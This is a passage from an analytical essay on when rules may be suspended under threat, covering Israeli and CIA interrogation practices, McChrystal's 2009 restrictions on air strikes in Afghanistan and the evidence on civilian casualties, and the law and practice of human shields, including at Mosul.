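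Human rights groups soon reported that interrogators were using force routinely. B'Tselem (1992), an Israeli organisation, described 41 Palestinians who had been interrogated. The authorities suspected none of them of the kind of terrorism the commission had in mind. They also released without charge seven of the nine people B'Tselem interviewed for *Torture During Interrogations* (1994). That same month, November 1994, ministers allowed the GSS additional methods. B'Tselem's director told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that people had begun to describe "the whole reality that we are living in" as a ticking bomb.

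These interviewees were not a random sample. B'Tselem's *Routine Torture* later estimated that the GSS interrogated 1,000 to 1,500 Palestinians a year and tortured about 85% of them. B'Tselem is a campaigning organisation, and Luban put the share lower, at two thirds. Even by his figure, interrogators used the exception on most of the people they interrogated.

The strongest evidence comes from Israel's State Comptroller, the state's own auditor, who admired the agency's work. The *Report of the State Comptroller Regarding Interrogations in the Israel Security Agency* (2000) covers 1988 to 1992, mainly in Gaza. Veteran and senior interrogators there deliberately and systematically broke the commission's rules. Some lied to courts or to their own superiors. Senior managers approved methods that were not on the commission's list and dropped some of its conditions. A parliamentary committee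 kept this summary secret until 2000.

The comptroller also wrote that interrogators were tempted to break the rules because, during the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987, the number of captives grew much faster than the number of interrogators, and more of the captives knew how to resist interrogation. If the rules made the job impossible, she wrote, the agency should have asked ministers to change them, but it never did. Until ministers changed them, the agency should have obeyed them, even if it stopped fewer attacks.

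FBI staff stayed well within their rules in 2001 because they feared for their careers. But interrogators in Gaza who used too much force were unlikely to be punished. Human Rights Watch knew of only one case between 1988 and 1994 in which interrogators went to jail for abusing a detainee.

#### What the judges did

Israeli judges briefly came close to issuing something like Dershowitz's warrants. On 13 November 1996 the Supreme Court, with the GSS's consent, barred the GSS from using force on a detainee, Muhammad Hamdan, while his petition was pending. The next day the GSS asked the judges to lift the ban because it now believed he knew about planned attacks. The judges read classified material, heard lawyers for both sides and lifted the ban that evening. They added that they were not authorising anything unlawful, and that no one had told them which methods the GSS intended to use.

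The comparison is only rough, because a real torture warrant would have to specify the methods. But any judge asked for one would face the same difficulty. He would have to decide within hours, on evidence the agency has selected and the captive's lawyer may not see, knowing that people could die if he refuses.

The Supreme Court of Israel finally ruled on the practice itself in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). The state argued that shaking, its harshest method, had prevented murderous attacks and was indispensable. One prisoner had died after interrogators shook him. The state's best example was Abd al-Rahman Ganimat, who had taken part in a Tel Aviv café bombing that killed three women. After the GSS interrogated his cell, a second bomb of the same kind was found in his village. Investigators said he had revealed crucial information only because of the interrogation.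 The court did not examine whether force had produced the information or whether ordinary questioning would have been enough.

All nine judges held that the methods were illegal. They prohibited shaking, depriving suspects of sleep to break them, and the "Shabach" position, in which interrogators tied a suspect to a low, tilted chair with a sack over his head while loud music played. The judges accepted that an interrogator who used force in an emergency might plead necessity if prosecuted. But they saw necessity as an excuse for someone who improvises in an unforeseen crisis, so it could not authorize standing orders about whom to shake and when. If the state wanted such orders, parliament would have to pass a law. Justice Kedmi agreed, but wanted to delay the ruling for a year and let the Attorney General approve exceptional methods in the meantime.

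Chief Justice Barak admitted the ruling might make it harder to fight terrorism. "A democracy must sometimes fight with one hand tied behind its back," he wrote, though he believed it still had the upper hand. Nobody has measured the ruling's effect on security. Suicide bombings increased sharply in 2001 and 2002, but a second uprising had begun in September 2000, so the timing is weak evidence of the ruling's effect.

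The judgment probably made physical force rarer. In July 2002 a senior security official told the newspaper *Haaretz* that the agency had since treated about 90 Palestinians as ticking bombs and used exceptional methods on them. That is roughly 30 a year, compared with B'Tselem's earlier estimate of at least 850 a year. The comparison is rough because the official counted only cases the agency classed as exceptional, while B'Tselem counted everyone it considered tortured.

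Over time the necessity defence became more like permission. HaMoked and B'Tselem reported in 2007 that Israeli officials openly acknowledged using physical pressure in ticking-bomb cases and usually approved it afterwards. In 2017 Israel's Supreme Court accepted internal guidelines under which interrogators consult senior officials about necessity before they use special methods. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the court refused to order a criminal investigation of interrogators whom a detainee accused of torture, and accepted that necessity could apply even when no one knew the date of an attack.

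The 1999 judges had left room for this by accepting that a bomb set to explode in several weeks could count as an immediate danger if the explosion was certain, and by letting the Attorney General issue guidelines on when not to prosecute. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel's *Accountability Denied* compares the protections around interrogators to the layers of an onion. An interrogator who expects his superiors to support him and the Attorney General to close the file has almost as much assurance as interrogators had under the Landau rules.

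### The CIA programme

In November 2001, CIA lawyers circulated a draft memorandum that cited "the Israeli example" as a possible basis for arguing that torture was necessary to prevent imminent harm. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government authoritative legal advice, went further. In a memorandum signed by Jay Bybee and largely written by John Yoo, it advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. It added that interrogators might plead necessity, and that the law against torture might not bind interrogations the president ordered in wartime. In a second memorandum, the office approved ten methods for interrogating one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a captive feel that he is drowning.

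The Israeli court had rejected this use of necessity less than three years earlier. The American lawyers offered it before anyone had acted, to reassure people planning a programme.

The CIA's treatment of Abu Zubaydah did not look like a response to a ticking bomb. In the summer of 2002, the agency kept him in isolation for 47 days without asking him a question, which is hard to explain if it believed that he could stop an imminent attack. Interrogators then waterboarded him at least 83 times in August.

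Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, announced its study of the programme in December 2014. The CIA had held at least 119 people and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them, according to *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (Feinstein, 2014). It had wrongfully held at least 26 of the 119, according to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*. That is more than a fifth, in a programme for captives the agency considered especially important, and it shows how often the "right man" condition can fail. Seven of the 39 produced no intelligence while the CIA held them.

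The committee's staff spent more than five years reviewing about 6.3 million pages of documents, KEYT reported. They examined 20 prominent cases that the CIA had presented as successes of its harsh methods. In some, they found no connection between the success and anything a detainee had said during or after coercion. In the others, the agency already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before being coerced.

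The CIA disputed the committee's account of 18 of the 20 cases. Its director, John Brennan, said interrogating detainees had helped stop attacks and save lives, but the agency said no one could know whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence, according to Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014). Most of the committee's Republicans dissented. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes their complaint that the study was politically motivated and that Brennan had called an earlier version a "prosecutor's brief".

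The Republicans had some grounds for complaint, because the staff did not interview the CIA officers involved. The study therefore can't prove that coercion never produced anything useful. But the CIA had chosen these examples to defend its programme, so they should have been the strongest ones available. The ticking-bomb argument also depends on showing that nothing but torture would have worked, and the CIA said in its reply that this was unknowable. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted that before 2001 the CIA had concluded from its own experience that coercion would "probably result in false answers".

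Breaking the rule also made prosecution harder. American prosecutors cannot use statements that interrogators obtained by torture, and disputes over tainted evidence have helped delay the trial of the men accused of planning the September 11 attacks. The trial had still not begun by mid-2025.

### Ways to suspend a rule

Landau and the Justice Department both wrote their exceptions in advance. Doing so gives interrogators clear instructions and lets a government prohibit the worst methods. It also removes interrogators' fear of punishment before anyone knows the facts of the case. Both governments kept the details secret, so outsiders could not see how often interrogators used the exception or whether they stayed within it.

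Dershowitz's judge would add an outside check but would depend on the agency for information. The FISA court depended on the FBI in the same way, but it could at least punish errors by refusing later requests. A judge who learns that a torture warrant rested on a mistake cannot undo the torture.

The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a third method in "Chaos and Rules" (2003). The rule stays absolute, and an official who believes he must break it acts illegally, then openly admits what he did. The public, acting through courts, juries or parliament, decides whether to punish or excuse him. Gross thought this uncertainty would deter officials from breaking the law unless they were convinced the danger was grave enough to risk prison. His proposal is close to what Shue had wanted in 1978.

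Daschner's case in Frankfurt is the best example I know of. He recorded his order in the police file. In 2004 a court convicted him and the detective over the threat, but imposed only suspended fines because of their motives. The European Court of Human Rights later criticised the penalties as far too light to deter others. Still, the case did not lead to a German programme of coercive interrogation. One case cannot show that the method works in general, and Germany was not facing a wave of bombings at the time.

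The method can fail because a frightened public may excuse almost anything. Dershowitz reported that when he asked audiences after September 2001 whether they would support non-lethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, almost everyone raised a hand. The method also depends on officials admitting what they did. CIA officers did not, and the public learned about the programme mainly from journalists and investigators. The Justice Department later reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees and closed its inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone.

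### States of emergency

Evidence on broader emergency powers points the same way, although these powers usually concern detention, searches and protest rather than torture. "When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?" (2020), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, covers 79 countries from 1970 to 2014. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist incidents, but less likely in election years, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally increased once an emergency was in force. Countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks.

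This last result does not support the claim that suspending rights makes a country safer. It also doesn't show that declaring an emergency causes terrorism, because governments declare emergencies when they expect more of it. Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied natural disasters, where there is no attacker to adapt. They found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They had not expected this, and suspected that some governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power.

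Temporary measures can outlast an emergency even in a democracy, as happened in France. The government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks it used the new powers to confine climate activists to their homes during a summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times. By the time it ended in November 2017, a new law had made versions of several of its powers permanent.

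An exception is most likely to stay rare if the official who uses it has no promise of immunity, must disclose what he did, and faces people outside his agency who are willing to punish him. A fixed end date can also help, but only if legislators let the power lapse. Torture is a poor candidate for such an exception because agencies conduct it in secret, on captives who may have no access to a lawyer, and based on intelligence they do not want to reveal.

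## Stricter rules of engagement in Afghanistan

The laws of war permit some attacks that kill civilians, but forbid attacks aimed at civilians and attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A commander can set tighter limits through rules of engagement, which are orders on when, against whom and with what weapons soldiers may use force. General Stanley McChrystal did so in July 2009, soon after taking command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Many of his soldiers thought the tighter limits gave the Taliban an advantage, but he thought they were the only way to win.

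### What the 2009 directive changed

On 4 May 2009 American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province during a long battle with the Taliban. American investigators concluded that at least 26 civilians had died, while Afghan officials put the number at 140. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), the investigators found the strikes lawful but recommended that troops not under direct or imminent threat make avoiding civilian deaths a priority.

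McChrystal issued his tactical directive on 2 July. The full text is secret, but *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) described its main provisions. If Taliban fighters took cover in a family's compound, the unit they were fighting could break contact and wait them out instead of calling for an air strike. Commanders could bomb homes only under very limited conditions. Afghan forces would carry out house searches, and foreign troops could not enter or fire at a mosque except in self-defence. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the goal was to reserve close air support (air strikes near friendly troops) for units in imminent danger of being overrun.

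The directive still allowed soldiers to defend themselves. But a unit under fire now had to show, often to an officer listening on a radio several miles away, that it could not safely withdraw.

McChrystal had spent years hunting insurgent leaders in Iraq and was willing to use force, but he argued that ISAF could not win by killing Taliban while it drove the population towards them. The Pulitzer Center quotes him telling senior officers that air power "contains the seeds of our own destruction" if they used it irresponsibly. In the directive, he admitted that restraint would put troops at risk, but wrote that an alienated population "produces far greater risks". In the model at the start, this means accepting a lower h (the share of effectiveness left under the rules) in the hope of a larger g (the gain in resources from keeping them).

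The limits were less new than the complaints about them suggested. British air commanders said the limits brought ISAF into line with procedures the Royal Air Force had followed for years, according to AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009).

According to the United Nations, civilian deaths caused by ISAF and Afghan government forces fell from 828 in 2008 to 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though ISAF was growing quickly. Critics pointed to the deaths of American soldiers in Afghanistan, which rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. But the number of American troops roughly tripled, so the risk to each soldier changed much less than the number of deaths did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the directive, because the troops were also moving into more dangerous districts.

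### The ambush at Ganjgal

The soldiers' case against the directive rests heavily on one battle. On 8 September 2009, Afghan troops and their American advisers walked up a valley in Kunar province, near the Pakistani border, to meet the elders of the village of Ganjgal. Taliban fighters ambushed them from several sides. The advisers called repeatedly for artillery. Gunners fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and then nothing from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m., according to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*. Five Americans and several Afghans died.

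The survivors blamed McChrystal's directive. Captain William Swenson, who had called for much of the artillery, complained to investigators that officers in an air-conditioned command post were second-guessing men under fire. The commentary *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) adds that advisers are lightly armed and have no aircraft or artillery of their own. A limit on fire support therefore hurts the smallest units most, because a large unit that is refused an air strike may still have mortars and more men nearby, while a dozen advisers may have only their rifles.

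The military's investigation found that the directive did not cause the lack of support. According to *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010), it blamed officers in the battalion's command post, who had failed to "competently track the battle". DVIDS's *Ganjgal investigation findings released*, an official summary, also says that the right staff had not helped plan the artillery and air support.

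One of the majors on duty said he refused to fire because he did not know where the friendly troops were, the radio messages were garbled, the requests were incomplete or inaccurate, and the targets were close to the village. The first three reasons would worry an artillery officer under any rules, since a shell aimed at the wrong spot could kill the men who asked for it. The investigators accepted that crowded radio channels had caused some confusion, but did not think this could explain nearly ten hours without artillery.

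The investigators were right that the directive's text allowed troops in this much danger to call for fire, but they were probably too quick to clear the directive of all blame. Only two months earlier, McChrystal had told officers to weigh proximity to a village, and a major who approved the fire could expect hard questions about any dead villagers. The military also had an interest in clearing a policy that its commander in Afghanistan had just announced. Bad planning and incompetent staff work probably caused most of the failure, and an exaggerated idea of the directive's restrictions probably made it easier to refuse fire support.

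Other units exaggerated the directive too. In "The Runaway General", the *Rolling Stone* article that led to McChrystal losing his job in June 2010, Michael Hastings described a printed card given to one platoon near Kandahar. Its instructions were to patrol only where the soldiers were reasonably certain they would not have to defend themselves with lethal force. The directive did not require this, and obeying the card would have kept them out of most of the places they had come to secure. Hastings wrote that McChrystal's rules had become distorted on their way down the chain of command.

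General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal, issued a new directive in August 2010. Many soldiers hoped he would loosen the limits. Instead, he extended the ban on air strikes and artillery to cover more than village compounds, according to Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement*, which cites *Time*. But he also barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive*.

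Each level of command has a reason to add a margin of safety to an order from above, and after four or five levels the margins can matter more than the order. Janet Reno's Justice Department had failed to solve the same problem at the FBI. Petraeus tried to solve it by making it a breach of orders to add restrictions without authorisation. This was sensible, but it is hard to know how well it worked, because a cautious officer could still turn down requests one at a time without writing a new rule.

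### Attacks after civilian deaths

McChrystal assumed that killing civilians leads to more attacks on soldiers. The economists and political scientists Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested this in "The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq" (2010). For Afghanistan, they used military records of about 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes. They compared districts where ISAF had harmed civilians with districts that had similar past trends in violence but no such incident.

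PRI (2013) reported the study's result as six extra clashes for each incident, the figure in the first version of the paper. In a later version, the researchers reduced it to about one extra clash in an average-sized district over the next six weeks, with violence staying higher for about six months. Restraint would clearly be in even a selfish soldier's interest if each mistake led to six extra clashes, but the case is less clear if it led to only one.

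The researchers concluded from the timing and location of the extra attacks that people near the incident wanted revenge, and that it took time for this to produce more fighters. Attacks did not rise at once, as they should have if villagers had simply stopped giving information to ISAF. The researchers also found no increase in distant districts, which suggests that news of the deaths had not stirred up the whole country.

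They found no similar lasting effect in Iraq, though later work found a brief one. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, report that a typical incident in which the American-led coalition harmed civilians led to about two more attacks in the average district over the following two weeks. The coalition also received about 1.6 fewer tips across the province in the following week. Losing even one tip can be serious, because a tip can give the location of a bomb under a road.

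The figures on tips come from *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2017), which used declassified records of calls to the coalition. It found that informing rose after insurgents killed civilians and fell after government forces did. The Iraqi evidence is unusually direct because it measures what civilians did as well as how many attacks followed.

In April 2010, an ISAF advisory team did its own study of Afghanistan for McChrystal's headquarters. It found that attacks on ISAF remained higher for fourteen weeks after ISAF killed civilians. Attacks on ISAF also rose, by less, after the Taliban killed civilians. Revenge can't easily explain this smaller increase, unless villagers blamed ISAF for deaths the Taliban had caused. Alternatively, civilians may die wherever fighting is about to get worse, in which case some of the later attacks would have happened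 anyway. Comparing districts with similar past violence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Even if the estimates are right, the soldier who takes the risk is usually not the one who benefits. A platoon that withdraws from a firefight faces the danger that day. The benefit may come three months later, when nobody plants a bomb on a road that another platoon patrols. A general can add up the gains across hundreds of incidents, but a sergeant has good reason to object if his men bear most of the risk.

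### How Afghans judged each side

In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) examined the opinions behind these patterns. Early in 2011, they surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mainly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban were strongest. Asking these men directly whether they supported the Taliban would have been dangerous, so the researchers used an endorsement experiment. They asked all the men about four reforms, such as a plan to fight corruption. A randomly chosen third heard that the Taliban supported the reforms, another third heard that foreign forces did, and the rest heard no endorsement. If men who heard the Taliban endorsement liked a reform better than men who heard none, the researchers took this as a sign of support for the Taliban.

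Men who said that ISAF had harmed them or their families supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men who said that the Taliban had harmed them supported the Taliban only slightly less, and ISAF no more than before. The researchers attributed this to group loyalty, which tends to make people blame circumstances when their own side harms them and bad character when outsiders do.

An unconstrained attacker may therefore suffer fewer consequences for killing civilians than a rule-bound defender does. The Taliban killed an estimated 2,080 civilians in 2010, compared with 440 deaths attributed to ISAF. Yet in the 2011 version of their paper, Lyall and colleagues reported that villagers thought the Taliban took more care to spare civilians. On a scale from 0 (never takes precautions) to 3 (always does), the men surveyed rated ISAF 0.56 on average and the Taliban 1.92.

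This result doesn't fully support either side of the argument. It suggests that harming a family hurts ISAF, which supports McChrystal. But the survey was done about eighteen months after his directive, and most of these villagers still thought ISAF rarely or never took precautions. Any benefit ISAF got from restraint therefore came from the families it did not harm, because its general reputation for care was very poor.

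The survey shows an association between harm and opinion, but each could influence the other. A man who already supports the Taliban may be quicker to blame foreigners for a damaged wall or a dead relative. Opinions had no consistent link to military records of violence near each village, which leaves this possibility open. The survey also counted property damage as harm, so the self-reports include much that the records miss.

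People's opinions also don't always predict their actions. Wright, Condra and colleagues, in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, used declassified military records and found that Afghans did respond to insurgent abuse by giving intelligence to security forces. A villager can dislike ISAF and still report the man who planted the bomb that killed his cousin. The Taliban had more freedom than ISAF to harm civilians, but doing so led civilians to inform on them.

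The survey also suggests that compensating families is a cheaper way to limit the damage. ISAF sometimes visited families it had harmed and paid them, typically about $2,500. Men whose families received such a visit showed almost no loss of support. But ISAF approached only 16% of the people who said it had harmed them, while the Taliban approached more than 60% of theirs. ISAF units also tended to avoid villages where they expected armed resistance, so the families they visited may have been the easiest to win back.

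#### Restraint and military success

Felter and Shapiro's best example of the benefits of restraint comes from Garmsir, a district of Helmand province. In January 2010, a rumour spread that American troops had defaced a Koran. An angry crowd threw rocks and bricks at US Marines and gave several concussions. The rules allowed the Marines to escalate, but none did, and the crowd went home after learning that the Taliban had invented the story. In the following months, the Marines' battalion was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told it where they were.

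The story is persuasive, but it is a single case. The battalion may have had good relations with the villagers before the riot, which could explain both its patience and the tips. Felter was also not a neutral observer, since he had led the advisory team that helped spread McChrystal's policy among the troops.

The Taliban won the war in 2021, which limits what anyone can claim for the policy. Their victory doesn't show that restraint failed, since by then most foreign troops had left and the Afghan government had collapsed for many reasons. The studies show that harming civilians probably made the fighting harder, but not that sparing them could have won the war.

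### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist rebels from 1999. Russian artillery often fired at villages almost at random, sometimes because the soldiers were drunk, so the shelled villages were not simply the ones with the most rebels. "Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?" (2009), by Lyall, who also worked on the Afghan survey, matched them with similar villages that had not been shelled. Over roughly the next three months, rebel attacks from shelled villages fell by 24% relative to the others, and deadlier shelling did not provoke more attacks.

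This is a serious problem for the view that brutality always backfires. Lyall's method is at least as good as those behind most of the Afghan findings, and he does not seem biased towards brutality, since he later published evidence that favours restraint. But he measured attacks, and a village may launch fewer of them because its young men have fled or died. Fewer attacks might be enough for a general who only wants to reduce violence, but they are weak evidence that the survivors would accept his government.

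Two studies of Vietnam found the opposite. "Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War" (Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, 2011) used American ratings of who controlled each hamlet in 1969 to compare bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had been under similar control beforehand. It found that bombing shifted control towards the Vietcong.

Pilots may have bombed hamlets where the Vietcong were already gaining, which would make it hard to tell what effect the bombing had. "Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention" (2018), by Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, addresses this problem by comparing hamlets with similar security scores. An American computer program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Planners saw the grade and used it to help choose targets. A hamlet just below a rounding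 threshold was therefore more likely to be bombed than one just above it, though the two were almost equally secure. The extra bombing increased the communists' military and political activity and weakened local government.

Dell and Querubin also compared villages on either side of a boundary between two military regions. US Marines on one side emphasised security and aid for villagers, while the US Army on the other relied more on overwhelming firepower. Villages on the Army's side had more insurgent attacks and worse opinions of the Americans. This comparison is weaker than the first because the two regions may have differed in other ways. But it is closer to what McChrystal was trying to do, because it compares two whole ways of fighting rather than the effect of additional bombing.

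In "Bombing to Lose?", Lyall later studied nearly 23,000 air strikes and shows of force, in which aircraft fly low without bombing, in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2011. He found that insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days after a strike, and that civilian deaths explained little of the increase. He thought insurgents attacked mainly to show that the bombing had not weakened them. If he is right, McChrystal was correct to limit air strikes but partly wrong about why this helped, and even a strike that kills only Taliban may lead to more attacks.

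### Why the results differ

How long researchers tracked the violence could explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Shelling may frighten people at first and drive them to join the rebels later. Lyall followed Chechen villages for only about three months, so he could have missed later revenge. But in Afghanistan the extra attacks appeared within six weeks, well inside that period.

A better explanation may be how much the army depends on what civilians know and can safely tell it. Villagers in Iraq could telephone a tip line, and Marines in Garmsir needed local people to show them where the bombs were. An army that depends on such help loses some of it whenever it angers a village. It has less help to lose if villagers know little or expect the rebels to kill informers.

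It also matters whether the army can cut civilians off from the rebels. Someone who wants revenge for a dead brother needs a rebel group he can reach and a place to hide. Chechnya had about a million people, and Russia filled it with troops and checkpoints. Afghanistan has nearly forty times the area, and Taliban fighters could retreat to Pakistan. The Vietcong had supply routes through Laos and Cambodia. The British victory in the South African War also fits this explanation, because the army put Boer families in camps and fenced off the countryside with wire and blockhouses.

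This last explanation fits the most cases, but a handful of wars is too few to test it properly, and it is easy to find a pattern once the results are known. If it is correct, unrestrained force works best for an army that already has enough troops to control almost everyone. ISAF never had that many. Abandoning the directive would probably have helped some units survive particular battles without giving ISAF the kind of control Russia achieved in Chechnya.

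### Looser American rules since 2025

The United States has since moved away from McChrystal's approach. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional war zones. Commanders could approve more of them without asking Washington and could target a wider range of people. In March, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its main offices for reducing civilian harm. One of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, studied past mistakes and advised commanders on avoiding new ones. Congress had required such a centre by law, so the Pentagon could strip it of staff more easily than abolish it. In September 2025, Hegseth told an assembly of generals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

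The first large campaign after these changes was the bombing of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, from March to May 2025. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths, counted at least 224 civilians killed in 52 days, compared with 258 in all American operations in Yemen over the previous two decades. One strike killed about 60 African migrants in a detention centre. The civilian-harm staff's job was to prevent that kind of mistake, although it might have happened even with their offices at full strength. The campaign was far more intense than earlier ones, so the change in rules can't explain the whole increase.

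The military benefit is just as hard to judge. The Houthis agreed in May 2025 to stop attacking American ships, but they sank two merchant ships in July. Nobody knows whether a more careful campaign would have achieved less. Yemen is also a poor test of McChrystal's theory. The United States fought there from the air and sea, with no patrols that depended on villagers to warn them about bombs, so most of the attacks that ISAF had hoped to prevent through restraint could not have happened.

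## Attackers who hide among protected people and systems

Under McChrystal's directive, units could wait when Taliban fighters took cover in a family's compound. A fighter who knows about such an order has a reason to hide there. Attackers have the same reason to use any protected asset, meaning a person, place or system that the defender may not attack or search freely. They have hidden in hospitals, in crowded houses and on rented American servers.

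### The law on human shields and hospitals

A fighter uses civilians as human shields when he relies on their presence to protect a military target from attack. *Human Shields*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, distinguishes active shielding (moving civilians towards the target) from passive shielding (moving the target towards civilians). The laws of war forbid both, in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to a compilation of the rules by Just Security, an online legal journal, the ban holds even if the civilians volunteer. The statute of the International Criminal Court is the only treaty that makes shielding a war crime.

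Fighters who force civilians to act as shields commit a crime, but the other side must still meet its own legal duties. The shields are still civilians, so an officer planning an attack must count them when judging whether the expected harm would be excessive. Their presence doesn't make the target legally immune, because the officer may still attack if the target is valuable enough. Lawyers disagree about whether people who volunteer as shields must be counted too.

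Hospitals have stronger protection. Under Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, *Discontinuance of protection of hospitals* (1949), a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its medical work, for "acts harmful to the enemy". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts* gives examples such as launching attacks from the building, storing weapons there, watching enemy troops from it or sheltering able-bodied fighters. Treating wounded soldiers and keeping small arms taken from them do not count.

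Even then, the attacking army must first give a warning, normally with a reasonable time limit, and may attack only if the misuse continues. ICRC legal advisers Rao and Breitegger (2025) add in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* that a strike must be a last resort. The army must still weigh the expected harm to patients and staff.

### Why shielding can pay

Suppose a gunman is firing from the roof of a house with n people inside. An officer could bomb the house, which would kill a share f of those people. He will accept at most T civilian deaths to stop this gunman. He therefore bombs the house only if

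fn ≤ T,

and the gunman is safe once he has more than T/f people beneath him.

The more the defender values civilians' lives, the fewer civilians the gunman needs around him to prevent a strike. As a hypothetical example, suppose the bomb would kill everyone in the house. If the officer will accept no civilian deaths, a single child is enough to protect the gunman. If the officer will accept two deaths, the gunman needs three civilians in the house, and if the officer will accept twenty, he needs twenty-one.

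An officer who ignores civilians takes this cover away, but their deaths may help the gunman's side. They can bring it recruits, as civilian deaths seem to have done for the Taliban, or turn foreign governments against the defender. If each death is worth b to the gunman's side, it gains bfn and loses one gunman. Full restraint, on the other hand, keeps him safe. So whether the officer shows full restraint or none, a gunman who cares nothing for the family does at least as well with them in the house as without them, unless taking them has some drawback for him.

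GCSP's *Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, from a security policy centre in Geneva, proposes enforcing the ban more strictly, discrediting those who break it and using tactics that get around the shields. The formula helps show what each remedy can do:

- Evacuation reduces n, though fighters can block the roads or shoot people who leave.
- Precision reduces f. If a smaller weapon would kill only a tenth of the people in the house, an officer who accepts two deaths can attack until the gunman has more than twenty people there.
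- Delay gives the gunman time to leave or soldiers time to reach the house. It works badly if he is killing people in the meantime.
- Punishment raises the cost of taking the family. It means little to a fighter who expects to die in the battle or already faces execution for other crimes.
- Evidence of who put the civilians in danger can reduce b, provided people believe it.

### Mosul

The Islamic State captured Mosul, an Iraqi city of about 1.5 million people, in June 2014. Iraqi forces retook it between October 2016 and July 2017 with air support from an American-led coalition. According to CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017), the plan of attack focused on protecting civilians, and coalition trainers taught elite Iraqi units how to do this while fighting in a city.

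The fullest account of the use of human shields is the *Report on the Protection of Civilians* (2017), by the UN mission in Iraq (UNAMI) and the UN human rights office. It concluded that the Islamic State forced thousands of civilians into areas where it was fighting, both to put them between itself and the Iraqi army and to increase civilian casualties. One witness said that after air strikes on 30 March 2017, fighters refused to let families collect their dead until the fighters had filmed the bodies. The group apparently wanted the footage for propaganda.

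Restraint sometimes worked. On 5 March 2017, fighters put 51 civilians on the ground floor of a house and reportedly later moved them to the front line. Iraqi troops stopped firing when they saw the civilians, which gained the fighters about a day. The troops reached the house the next day and rescued 48 people, although the explosives they used to get in wounded three children.

On 17 March, a coalition aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in the al-Jadida neighbourhood to kill two snipers. At least 105 civilians died. Coalition investigators said that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi army had known people were inside, and that explosives planted by the Islamic State had brought down the building. Witnesses told UNAMI that fighters had forced at least 140 people into a house in the area and put snipers on its roof. Human shields can deter an officer only if he knows they are there,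 so if both accounts are right, the fighters either failed to make the civilians visible or wanted them to die.

The outrage did give the Islamic State some relief. An Associated Press investigation, published in VOA's *Cost of Victory in Mosul*, reported that the coalition and Iraqi forces halted the fight for three weeks. Commanders told Iraqi special forces to request strikes on gardens and roads beside their targets instead of on buildings. The pause cannot have been complete, because UNAMI recorded deadly air strikes on 27 March, 30 March and 4 April. Special forces officers said they soon went back to fighting as before.

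The Iraqi government had made shielding easier by telling families to stay at home when the battle began. It feared a humanitarian crisis if they all fled, and late funding had delayed work on the camps. By late May it was reportedly dropping leaflets that urged people to leave through secured corridors. On 1 June, Islamic State fighters shot at least 163 people who were fleeing one neighbourhood, reportedly because they wanted to keep civilians there as shields. The threat of punishment was also weak, because Iraq had not joined the International Criminal Court and its own courts had no jurisdiction over international crimes.

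The coalition also loosened its rules when the Iraqi advance stalled in late December 2016, with the Pentagon letting more ground commanders call in air strikes with less oversight. UNAMI found that air strikes killed 29 civilians in the battle for eastern Mosul and 461 in the battle for the west. The looser rules may have contributed to the higher toll in the west, but the fighting there was also longer and more intense, and these figures don't isolate the effect of the rules.

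#### Who killed the civilians

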